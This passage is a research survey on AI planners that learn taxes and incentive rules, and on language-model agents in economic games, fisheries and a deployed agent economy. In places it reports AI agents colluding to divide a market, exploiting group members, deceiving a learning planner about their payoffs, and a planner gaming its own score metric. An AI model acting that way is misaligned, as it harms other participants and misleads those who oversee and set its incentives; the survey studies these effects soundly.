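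Players clearly preferred the simple rule to the planner. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. But the comparison favored the simple rule, because players under it had read an explanation of how it worked, while those under the planner had read only that it aimed to help everyone make as much money as possible. The ratings may therefore reflect the explanation as much as the rule, although being able to explain a rule is itself an advantage.

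A final experiment tested whether the planner worked only on beginners. Eighty groups played three games in a row under either the new planner or the proportional rule. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had read that keeping 29% of each offer would sustain the pool.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to 50 simulated individuals in a network. Each is at the center of a local pool that it shares with its neighbors, and individuals tend to copy neighbors who earn more. The planner learned to sustain cooperation in seven of eight runs when it began by imitating hand-written rules, but failed in all eight without this initial imitation. One of the rules shifts between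 equal and proportional sharing, as in the human study.

The researchers then approximated the planner with a readable rule. It mixes equal sharing, proportional sharing and leaving resources with the individual at the center, with weights that depend on local wealth and the number of neighbors. The rule sustained cooperation on new networks of all four types tested, in runs much longer than those in training, while the neural planner's results deteriorated on two of the types. These results come from simulation, without human players or clones.

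### Planning for players who are still learning

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained a planner without human data, using simulated players as they learned. In an inner loop, new players start with random policies and adjust them by gradient steps while the planner's policy stays fixed. In an outer loop, the planner improves its policy based on its total score over the players' learning process. It therefore learns to do well both while players adapt and after they have settled.

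One version of the planner differentiates through all of the players' learning steps, much as MetaGrad differentiates through one. Another version needs no access to the players' parameters. It runs the inner loop 256 times with slightly different planner policies, then shifts the planner's policy toward those that scored well.

The researchers first tested the method in 12 two-player games, where the planner was one player and could influence the other only through its own moves. Both versions matched the best alternative strategy in 11 games and significantly outperformed it in the prisoner's dilemma. The alternatives included always defecting and tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

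They then used the first version in the investment game from the Democratic AI study to maximize the players' total earnings. With both simulated learners and people, it did better than four other rules, which divided the fund equally, at random, in proportion to coins contributed, or in proportion to the fraction contributed. Each of the 236 human groups played one game with equal division and then ten rounds under each of two rules.

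Balaguer and colleagues' result with human players is less secure than those of the other studies. They present it as a graph, without a significance test. When a player dropped out, the computer made random moves in that player's place. These moves made up 39% of all responses. The researchers excluded them from the analysis, but the remaining players had already reacted to them.

If the result holds, it qualifies the finding that planners need human data. The planner in *The Good Shepherd* trained only on self-interested learners and still transferred to people, whereas the planner trained that way in the Democratic AI study neglected the richer player. The planners' different goals may explain this. A planner that seeks votes can gain by favoring three players over one, but a planner that seeks high total earnings needs the richest player to keep contributing. The Democratic AI study compared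 training on clones of human players with training on self-interested learners, but only for planners that seek votes. Repeating the comparison for planners that seek high total earnings would test this explanation.

### The limits of imitated players

Except in the tax experiment, the researchers tested each policy on new people in the game the planner had trained on. A policy's success shows that the simulated players resembled new people from a similar group in that game. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, the published version of the common-pool study, notes that all its participants came from the UK and the US, and that the results may not hold in more complex settings. The stakes were also low. The full pool was worth £1.60 at the game's exchange rate, so the players' choices are weak evidence of how people behave when a year's income depends on the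 rules.

Clones are also less reliable under rules that differ from those in their training data. In the common-pool study, they correctly predicted the effects of the simple rule, which was new to them but not very different from their training data. That data covered a range of rules between equal and proportional, as well as games run by early prototypes of the planner. The researchers also used clones to estimate that games would last 271 rounds on average under the learned planner and 105 under the proportional rule. This estimate is much less certain because no human group played for more than about 40 rounds at a time.

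Tacchetti and colleagues describe a paradox in which a planner needs good models of people to find a good rule, but training those models requires data from people living under that rule. *HCMD-zero* (2022) responds by alternating between collecting data and improving the rule. It starts with a random rule, collects people's votes, trains clones on them, finds a better rule, and tests it on new people. Tacchetti and colleagues report that about seven cycles produced a rule more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. A government could hardly begin with random taxes, but it could adjust an existing tax in small steps.

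Even repeated data collection can miss sudden changes in a group. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which spread much faster once enough people owned one. A clone trained only on data from the slow early stage has no basis for predicting the jump. Tax avoidance could spread in the same way if a scheme became cheap and familiar once enough people used it.

Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people who know their behavior will train a planner may try to influence the policy it learns. A model that imitates people who had no reason to do this cannot predict how others would do it. In the Democratic AI study, participants earned money only from their own games, and the researchers tried to prevent them from taking part again, so they had almost nothing to gain by misleading the planner. Taxpayers would have more to gain, because their behavior would help set the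 rates they later paid.

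## Language-model agents under taxes, sanctions and contracts

Unlike a policy-gradient learner, a language model can read a tax schedule and react to it before paying the tax. In the experiments below, the agents' parameters never change. The agents learn only from their prompts, the text they receive before each decision, which usually contains the rules and a record of past actions and payoffs. Researchers call this in-context learning.

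In-context learning can shorten the delay that caused black-box planners to fail in Escape Room, because an agent may respond to a payment in the same round. But it provides no learning update for a meta-gradient planner to differentiate through. An agent forgets anything that drops out of its prompt, so theorems that assume sublinear regret over a long history are unlikely to apply. A language model may also respond differently to two descriptions of the same fine, so wording becomes part of the incentive, unlike for a policy-gradient learner that receives only the reward.

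### The LLM Economist

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates a tax system in which language models play both the workers and the planner. All run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. Each of the 100 workers has a fixed skill, drawn from a distribution fitted to US census data, and a persona, such as an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. At each step a worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week and earns its skill times its hours. All workers receive equal shares of the tax revenue.

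At the start of each tax year, the planner can raise or lower each of seven marginal rates by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt contains the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare, and the best schedules so far. The planner learns the incentives only through changes to this prompt. Welfare is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by that worker's income, so poorer workers count for more.

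The simulation's prompts include some of the reasoning that workers would otherwise have to do. In one prompt, a worker is told that its utility fell when it worked less, that its hours are therefore too low, and that it should work more than 10 hours. The worker only has to follow this advice, so its adaptation depends partly on a search procedure that the researchers wrote in English.

Even with this help, workers needed time to adjust to a new tax. The table shows welfare, as a percentage of the best achievable, for different tax year lengths.

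| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

The runs with longer tax years also had more steps in total, but the planner didn't always get to set taxes more times. It set them about 39 times in the first row, 47 in the fourth and 23 in the last. The short years failed because workers' utility kept changing for up to 120 steps after each new schedule. Language-model workers can read the new rates immediately, but a planner still has to wait for them to find a good response.

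The planner's prompt mattered about as much as the length of the year. The planner reached 84.9% of the best welfare when its prompt had one sentence telling it to explore and another telling it to settle on what had worked. It reached 77.9% without the first sentence and 63.0% without the second.

Karten and colleagues compared the learned taxes with the 2024 US federal rates and with schedules based on the Saez formula. With the seven US brackets, the learned schedule raised welfare by 93% over the federal rates, while a schedule that the researchers found by grid search and count as a Saez solution raised it by 114%. In a simpler economy with three brackets, a schedule calculated from the Saez formula also beat the learned one. Both reported comparisons conflict with the abstract's claim that the planner improves welfare relative to Saez solutions.

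These comparisons show that the planner did not find the best schedule near its own solution. The researchers derived both Saez-type schedules by modifying that solution, so the comparisons cannot tell us how an economist would have done without the planner.

The 93% gain over the US rates is harder to interpret because much of it could come from choosing taxes that the personas approve of. In the seven-bracket economy, a language model also judges whether each worker is satisfied with its taxes. The entrepreneur, for example, wants to keep at least 65% of its next dollar. The researchers set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that being one bracket away from what the worker wants halves its utility. Removing that penalty would double the worker's utility even if its hours and income stayed the same.

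In another version, the workers elect the planner every tax year, after the candidates publish their platforms and proposed taxes. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. The Democratic AI study raised the same concern about a planner that seeks the votes of a majority. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with each new schedule. These are single runs, so they don't show how common such outcomes are.

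### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Karten and colleagues used one model for every agent, while *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired six models with each other in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to maximize their own points. In the unmodified games, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

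The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition has the same agents play again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. They see what happened in the last three rounds.
- Reputation gives each agent new partners every round and shows it their recent record. A fuller version adds the records of those partners' earlier partners.
- Mediation lets agents hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan they all know in advance.
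- Contracts let agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Mediation can produce cooperation without any payments. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a mediator cooperates for both agents when both delegate, but defects for an agent that delegates alone, delegating is never worse than refusing. If its partner delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating and 1 by refusing and defecting. If its partner refuses and defects, the agent gets 1 either way.

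Tewolde and colleagues fixed the type of mechanism, but the agents wrote the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a design, and the agents voted on which to use. They did not refine their proposals over repeated attempts, so the incentives were neither fixed in advance nor learned from results.

The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column gives results from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

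| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Cooperation rises in the last column because models that used the mechanisms badly lose their users, not because any model changes its behavior. GPT-4o, for instance, scored only 24% under mediation.

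Without a mechanism, the same pressure made outcomes worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found this in larger populations too. They asked three models to write strategies as computer programs, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited, and then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. When the games had larger groups of players, selfish strategies took over and welfare was low. Competition between users therefore seems to favor cooperation only if the rules already reward it.

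In theory, repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in these games, although universal defection remains an equilibrium. The large gaps between these mechanisms' results therefore reflect how well the models used them. Reputation did badly partly because models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet.

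The scores behind these averages were also uneven. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 114% and Claude 56%. Full cooperation gives the group its highest possible total in these games, so Gemini's gains above 100% must have come at other agents' expense. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, mainly when occasional defectors were still common.

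### Sanctions in a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents discuss and harvest a shared resource, such as a fishery. Unlike in the CoopEval games, agents can permanently destroy this resource, which grows back only if they leave enough of it. Only the most powerful models of the time could sustain it. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the original results, including the advantage of larger models.

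A cooperative group may still be easy to exploit. In *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026), one greedy agent emptied a fishery within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not stop it. Results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 in four families of models when the researchers added a fixed rule that let a majority vote to return an agent's catch to the water. Because this rule directly repairs the damage, it can work even if the greedy agent never changes its behavior. The result is therefore good evidence for the rule as a safeguard, but weaker evidence that sanctions deter language models.

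Other experiments give agents sanctions modeled on those in studies of people. In *Behavior in Silico*, Dante rebuilt a 1992 common-pool experiment by Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner on whether people manage a shared resource better when they can talk and penalize each other. Dante reports that language-model agents reproduced the central results, and then varied the governance rules, models and prompts to test how robust the replication was. The experimenter set the rules rather than having a planner learn them. The models had probably read about the original findings, which are famous, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than correctly predicting the results of a new experiment would be.

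In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents choose each round between two options fixed by the experimenters: a group whose members can reward and punish each other, and a group without sanctions. Some models increased their contributions to the common fund and kept them high. Defection and instability occurred mainly in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without reasoning also defect in one-round games, so reasoning alone does not explain selfish play.

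### Laws that agents write for themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the agents also make the rules. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. After each harvest, they discuss possible laws and write them as short Python programs, which can cap catches, impose fines, move fish between accounts or expel a member. A test run checks each law and shows voters its immediate effects. Laws that win a majority apply automatically in every later round. The agents therefore create and revise the incentives during play, but no algorithm optimizes those incentives.

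Each agent needs 7 fish per round, or 35 for the group, and drops out permanently if it runs short and has no savings. The fish left after a harvest double, up to the lake's capacity, so the group can sustainably catch half of that. The table shows how often a community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, in 40 runs per condition across eight models.

| Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
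|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws raised survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but made almost no difference when fish were scarce. The first result is uncertain because the difference is nine runs out of 40 and is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

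In the last row, the lake can eventually feed only four agents. The group could survive by expelling one member, since Rehm does not count expulsion as starvation. Agents often proposed expulsion laws but almost never passed them. Across all three conditions, they passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of the expulsion proposals for which the test run named the victim. Under the most severe scarcity, 91 of the 118 proposals with named victims would have expelled at least two agents at once, which was more than necessary.

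To find out why agents rejected these laws, Rehm took an expulsion law from one of the runs and put slightly different versions of it to a vote. When the law took effect immediately and the test run named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favor. When it expelled someone only in a later round, so that the test run showed no victim, 54.7% were in favor. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most of them had noticed what the law did. Showing voters the full program lowered support for both versions, but the delayed version still had more support.

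Two other changes raised survival under the most severe scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%. Extended reasoning led agents to propose and pass more expulsions. A starting reserve of 100 fish made expulsion almost unnecessary. The final shortfall is 7 fish per round, so the reserve could cover it for all 12 rounds. But agents also had to keep the harvest sustainable and pass a law to share out the reserve, and they did both in only about a quarter of runs.

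### Fines against collusion

Cooperation between agents in a market can harm everyone else. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether fines could stop two firms run by language models from dividing a market between them. Each firm decides how much of two products to make, and the price of each product falls as the firms make more of it. The firms cannot talk to each other, but each sees past prices, quantities and profits.

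In the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, two firms can each make two products, and each product's price is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price of each product is about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, at 60 units, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800.

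For a sanction to deter collusion, the researchers require that its probability times its cost to the firm be at least the gain from collusion. Here the gain is about 356 per round. If dividing the market leads to a sanction a quarter of the time, the sanction must cost at least 1,422.

The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules, and the second had a written ban on collusion in the prompt. In the third, a program monitored the market and gave offending firms a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and firms that complied could return to good standing. The researchers fixed this sequence of sanctions in advance. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with the sanctions, while the written ban produced no reliable improvement.

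The ladder clearly changed behavior, but besides the fines, firms received a notice every round with their current status, the penalties and advice on how to recover. Testing the notices without the fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

Another weakness is that the study rates collusion by how much firms specialize and how concentrated each market is, relative to competition, rather than by price. In the earlier experiment, firms often settled at around 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the values above, this would give a price of 57.5, lower than the competitive price, and each firm would earn slightly less than by competing. On the study's scale, it would still count as severe collusion. The fall from 50% to 5.6% therefore shows that firms specialized less, but customers may not have paid lower prices.

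### Prompts, training text and the choice of model

Changing the wording of a prompt can have as large an effect as changing the incentive. Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would expel them from the group when there was too little food for everyone. With no extra text, 34% of votes were in favor. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%, though the law and its consequences were the same each time. An experiment with a single prompt therefore cannot show whether an incentive would work under a different prompt.

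Training text also affects how models play, though its effect is harder to measure. The models in CoopEval did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in the models' training text. Researchers could test this by changing the payoffs and the story so that the familiar solution no longer works. Gasztowtt and colleagues ran a related test on language-model planners, which performed worse when the prompt no longer described the game.

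The choice of model can change the direction of a result. In Rehm's abundant fishery, laws improved survival for five of the eight models and reduced it for one, Mistral Small 4. Karten and colleagues used a single model, so their 100 workers have different personas but may share the same mistakes. They acknowledge that a larger or smaller model could change the speed of adaptation and the level of welfare.

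More capable models are not necessarily easier to govern. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026), 30 agents can form groups to share a fixed cost, and each group's leader can take reward from its members. Members can leave, but this threat weakens as the group grows. If the shared cost is 30, losing one member raises the leader's share by 5 per round in a group of three, but by only 0.33 in a group of ten. The researchers fixed these incentives and gave GPT-6 Luna and the larger GPT-6 Sol the same decisions. The models were about equally willing to lead, but Sol more often started exploiting its members.

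### A deployed agent economy

Evidence from outside simulations is still scarce. Willis and colleagues cite a case in which AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some offline. This is a real externality, but nobody was testing an incentive to prevent it. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no existing system combines agents with their own goals, shared rules, real autonomy, and large-scale, lasting interaction.

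*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) is a rare direct study of incentives in a running system. On AITRAP, a public platform launched in October 2026, 22 agents, each running a different commercial language model, earn credits by adding steps to chains of reasoning. They produced about 96,000 steps in the first nine days. The operator set the rewards and taxes and changed them twice during those nine days, so the incentives were not learned.

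On October 21, the platform announced a tenfold reward for continuing a chain of reasoning at a depth of four steps or more. Ten times the basic reward of 20 would be 200 credits. The system actually paid a bonus of 180, which is close, but only under conditions that the announcement left out:

- The agent had to be the first to continue another agent's step, and could do so only once.
- The earlier step had to be of a particular type, and its author's first of that type at that point in the chain.
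- A third agent later had to continue the new step as well.

Lei and Lei identified these conditions gradually. Over three days, participants on the platform's message board checked proposed versions of the rule against actual payments and ruled out several with counterexamples. The researchers then examined all 354 steps that met the earlier conditions in the largest set of chains. Another agent had continued 53 of these steps, and 36 of those earned the bonus. None of the other 301 did. The researchers still can't explain why the remaining 17 continued steps earned no bonus, even though one of them created the platform.

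The study does not estimate how much the agents lost because of the gap. By a rough calculation from its figures, the average bonus over the 354 cases was about 18 credits, less than a tenth of the announced 200. An agent that took the announcement literally would have greatly overvalued these continuations. The hidden conditions also penalized some harmless behavior. If an agent continued its own step, perhaps because it had more to add, nobody could earn the bonus for continuing that step afterward.

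The platform's official rules page listed some rewards incorrectly but described the income tax accurately. Several days after the October 21 changes, the page still listed the old rewards for some actions. From late November, the system recorded the same basic reward of 100 for every type of action, but the page continued to list different ones. The income tax took 25% of an agent's first 200 credits each day, 50% of the next 200 and 75% of the rest, and all 382 tax records that the researchers checked matched this schedule.

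It is much less clear whether the agents responded to any of these incentives. Between October 19 and October 25, the four most active agents' share of the platform's activity score fell from 97.2% to 49.4%. The operator changed the tax and the rewards in that period, but also replaced a program that had steered some agents toward one type of action. The new program may have caused the fall, rather than the agents' response to the new incentives. The researchers do not attribute it to any one change. Many of their measurements also cannot be checked, because they did not save the underlying data.

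## How agents and planners game a learned incentive scheme

High earners in Gather-Trade-Build, the AI Economist's simulated economy, learned to reduce their tax through income shifting, earning a lot in some years and little in others. Zheng and colleagues use the broader term "tax gaming" and distinguish it from tax evasion, which the agents could not attempt because the planner observed all their income.

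### Income shifting

Suppose the marginal tax rate is 10% on the first 10 coins of yearly income, 60% on the next 30 and 10% on everything above 40. An agent can earn 80 coins over two years.

| Income in each year | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 80 and 0 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An agent that earns everything in one year saves 15 coins in tax, because its income passes through the 60% bracket only once. If four agents share the revenue equally, each receives 3.75 coins less. The agent that shifted its income still gains 11.25 coins, and the other three together lose the same amount.

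An agent can lower its tax by moving income to another year only if the marginal rate is lower there. If rates never fall as income rises, a coin moved from a low-income year to a high-income year is taxed at the same rate or a higher one, so the agent pays least by earning the same amount every year. Under the US rates, an agent that earns 40 coins in each of two years pays 9.31 in total, but it would pay 13.46 if it earned all 80 in one year. Zheng and colleagues found no income shifting under the US schedule. The AI Economist's rates were highest in the middle brackets and lower above them, so an agent could reduce its total tax by concentrating its income in fewer years.

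Shifting income between years is easy in Gather-Trade-Build because taxable income is the change in an agent's coins over the year. A builder can buy wood and stone in one year, which lowers that year's income, and build the houses in the next. Its utility depends on its total coins, not on what it spends each year, so an irregular income does it little harm. People who pay rent every month have less freedom to do this, although investors and business owners can often choose when to take a profit.

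The AI Economist lost more revenue as shifting increased, but it still collected the most revenue of the taxes tested. In their 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues found that agents varied their incomes between tax years and that the learned tax performed well anyway. The planner trained with agents that shifted income, so its score already reflected the lost revenue when it chose the rates.

More yearly incomes fell between 204 and 510 coins under the learned tax than under the other taxes, but part of this increase may come from agents shifting income between years instead of doing extra work. An agent that earns 300 coins one year and nothing the next adds an income to that bracket, even though it earns the same total as an agent that earns 150 each year.

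The simplest defense is to require that rates never fall with income. This would rule out the AI Economist's schedule, and also the Saez schedule, whose rates mostly fell with income in this economy. Low rates at the top encourage the most productive agents to keep working, so the restriction could reduce output by more than the revenue it saves. Zheng and colleagues did not test it. The restriction also works only if the rates stay the same from year to year, because a planner that taxes everyone at 20% one year and 40% the next gives agents a reason to move income into the lower-tax year.

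Taxing average income over several years would remove the gain from shifting income under any fixed schedule. In the example, the agent that earned 80 and then 0 would pay 38, the same as the agent that earned 40 twice. But the planner would have to wait until the end of the period to settle the bill, and an agent might have spent the money by then.

### A planner that inflates its own score

Planners can also exploit weaknesses in the measure of their own success. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, their meta-gradient planner, MetaGrad, set taxes for agents that had already learned to work untaxed. The planner's score, equality times productivity, peaked at about episode 1,300, when high taxes on the more skilled agents had made incomes almost uniform after redistribution. Productivity then collapsed, and the agents were least active near episode 8,900. The planner changed its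 rates, and productivity recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000 with little change in equality. At episode 100,000, the agents earned more before redistribution than they had at the early peak.

Redistribution raises equality immediately, but agents need many episodes to learn that extra work is no longer worthwhile. Suppose four agents hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, which gives a score of 67. If a new tax evens out their holdings, the score rises to 100 before any agent has changed its behavior. If output later falls by half, the score drops to 50. MetaGrad estimates the effect of a tax over only one learning update, so its estimate includes nearly all of the gain in equality and very little of the loss in output.

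The planner would have rejected this tax if it had applied the same formula after the agents had adapted. A planner could therefore look further ahead, or test each tax until behavior settles, as Gasztowtt and colleagues did with their language-model planners. Both approaches need more computation or training for each tax. Here the low point came about 7,600 episodes after the peak, so looking a few updates further ahead would probably not have been enough. A government that judged a new tax by its first year could make the same mistake.

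### Holding back from a planner that learns

A planner that learns from agents' behavior gives them a reason to change that behavior. Suppose an agent can produce 10 units a year, and the planner sets the second year's tax after seeing the agent's first-year output.

| Output in year 1 | Output in year 2 | Levy in year 2 | Agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 13 |

Holding back costs the agent 5 coins in the first year and saves it 6 in the second. Total output falls by 5, and the planner's revenue falls from 8 to 2. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It depends on how much the agent values the future. If a coin next year is worth only 0.8 of a coin now, the saving is worth 4.8, less than the 5 the agent gives up, so it no longer gains by holding back.

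Researchers study the general problem in Stackelberg games, in which a leader (here, the planner) commits to a strategy and a follower responds. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) starts from the observation that agents who expect to meet the leader again will generally not reveal information it could use against them. It proposes leaders that learn more slowly in exchange for more honest behavior, and that can learn from responses that are only approximately best. In the example, a planner that reacted less strongly might set a levy of 6 instead of 8 after an output of 10. The agent would then keep 14 by working normally and 13 by holding back. The planner would collect 6, less than the original 8 but three times what it gets from an agent that holds back.

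An agent can also pretend to have different payoffs. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers that consistently behave like another type, so that the leader learns the wrong type. Helou's planner, which searches for the smallest payment that secures an action, would be vulnerable to this. An agent that loses 0.4 by taking the action could refuse every offer below 0.7. The search would settle near 0.7, and the agent would gain about 0.3 each time it took the action afterward. Helou's theorem rules this out by assuming that the agent has low regret whatever the planner pays.

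An agent can work out how to deceive the planner even in a complicated game. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that a follower can always compute its best set of fake payoffs in polynomial time, so the computation grows only moderately with the size of the game. If the fake payoffs would leave the leader with several equilibria to choose from, the follower can adjust them so that only one remains, with an arbitrarily small loss in its own payoff.

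The planner can defend itself by choosing a policy that already allows for agents imitating one another. Suppose an action is worth 1 to the planner, two thirds of agents lose 0.4 by taking it, and the rest lose 0.7. If the planner pays each agent what its behavior suggests it needs, they all act like the agents who lose 0.7, and the planner keeps 0.3 per agent. If it commits to offering all agents just over 0.4 however they behave, those who lose 0.7 refuse, but the planner keeps about 0.6 from each of the others, which averages about 0.4 across all agents.

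This defense suits a planner that maximizes what it keeps for itself, but it lowers total welfare because a third of the agents no longer take an action that would have produced a net gain of 0.3 per agent. A planner that counts everyone's reward equally loses nothing by overpaying, as long as it can raise the money without discouraging other activity.

The policy-gradient agents in most of the simulations had little opportunity to learn these tactics. They maximize reward within an episode, so they have no reason to accept less now to influence how the planner learns between episodes. In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner also resets its rates within each episode after seeing the previous year's incomes. Because there are only four agents, one agent could try to influence those rates. But Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the planner did just as well without any observations, so the agents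 probably had little to gain by misleading it. These simulations therefore provide little evidence about how a learning planner would do against taxpayers who plan several years ahead.

### Owners who mislead their own agents

The owner of a learning agent can plan ahead even if the agent does not. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study people who give their agents some private information, such as a production cost, and let the agents play a repeated game. The agents have sublinear regret and do their best with the information they receive, but owners can still gain by giving them false information.

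In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product. With the numbers scaled up for readability, the price is 120 minus total output, and each unit costs 60 to make. The table shows the outcomes the agents reach for different reported costs, with profits based on the true cost.

| Costs reported to the agents | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 (true) | 20 and 20 | 80 | 400 and 400 |
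| 45 and 60 | 30 and 15 | 75 | 450 and 225 |
| 48 and 48 | 24 and 24 | 72 | 288 and 288 |

An agent told that its cost is 45 produces more, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. This raises the first owner's profit from 400 to 450. The second owner can gain the same way, and when both misreport, the result is the last row, where neither can gain by changing its report. Both firms are worse off than if both had told the truth, although their customers pay less. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, false reports leave both owners better off.

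Learning agents can also undermine a rule designed to encourage honesty. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly does best to bid what the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan, citing a companion paper, report that owners of learning agents have reason to misstate this value in second-price auctions but prefer to report it truthfully in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid.

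Yang and colleagues argue that truthful reporting is generally not an issue in complex simulations like theirs, because an agent's preferences are simply its reward function. That is reasonable inside a simulation, but an agent that works for somebody has an owner with separate preferences, who can choose a reward function that misrepresents them. The planner may then optimize incentives for preferences that nobody has. A charge based on measured harm is harder to manipulate in this way, because the planner does not need to know what the agent gains.

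### Planners that exploit learners

A planner that maximizes what it keeps can also exploit how agents learn. Suppose that in each round an agent can work hard, which produces 20 and costs it 7.5, work lightly, which produces 10 and costs it 2, or do nothing. The planner pays the agent a share of the output and keeps the rest. The best fixed share for the planner is just over 55%. The agent then works hard and gains 3.5 per round, while the planner keeps 9.

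Now suppose the agent always picks the option that would have earned it the most, on average, under the payments so far. The planner pays a 55% share for 400 rounds and then nothing for 700 rounds. Once the payments stop, the average share drops below 55% and the agent switches to light work. It keeps doing light work until the 700 rounds are over, because the average stays above 20%, the level at which light work is worthwhile.

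| Over 1,100 rounds | Planner keeps | Agent gains | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 55% | 9,900 | 3,850 | 22,000 |
| 55% for 400 rounds, then nothing | 10,600 | 0 | 15,000 |

The agent ends up with nothing, but it has no regret in the usual sense, because no single option would have earned it more over the whole period. Such learners are called mean-based. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) cites a 2019 proof that a planner facing them can earn more than its best fixed commitment would earn.

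To protect itself, the agent needs to meet a stricter standard, low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much the agent would have gained by replacing one option with another in only the rounds where it chose the first. In the example, the agent would have saved 1,400 by doing nothing in the 700 rounds of unpaid work. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that if an agent's average swap regret goes to zero, so does the planner's advantage over its best fixed commitment. This protection requires a learning algorithm designed to achieve low swap regret, and the policy-gradient methods in the simulations don't guarantee even low ordinary regret.

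### Exploitation through payments between agents

Two agents trained with Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. But when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent defected and rewarded the learner for cooperating. Before counting those rewards, the LIO agent's payoff was about 0 and the learner's about −3, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them −1 each.

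The learner may still have been better off than without the rewards. If both agents defect, each gets −2. With a reward of 1.1 for cooperating with a defector, the learner gets −1.9, a gain of only 0.1, and nearly all the benefit goes to the LIO agent. In a version of Escape Room, the learner could end up worse off because it kept pulling the lever for too little reward. It had probably almost stopped trying other actions. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent agents from using incentives to exploit others. Letting recipients refuse rewards would help only if they noticed that the deal had become bad.

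Agents can also extort cooperation from others without transferring reward to them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trained agents that take into account how their opponents learn. Against ordinary learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents found strategies that closely resemble zero-determinant extortion, which ensures that the extorting agent's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its opponent's gain.

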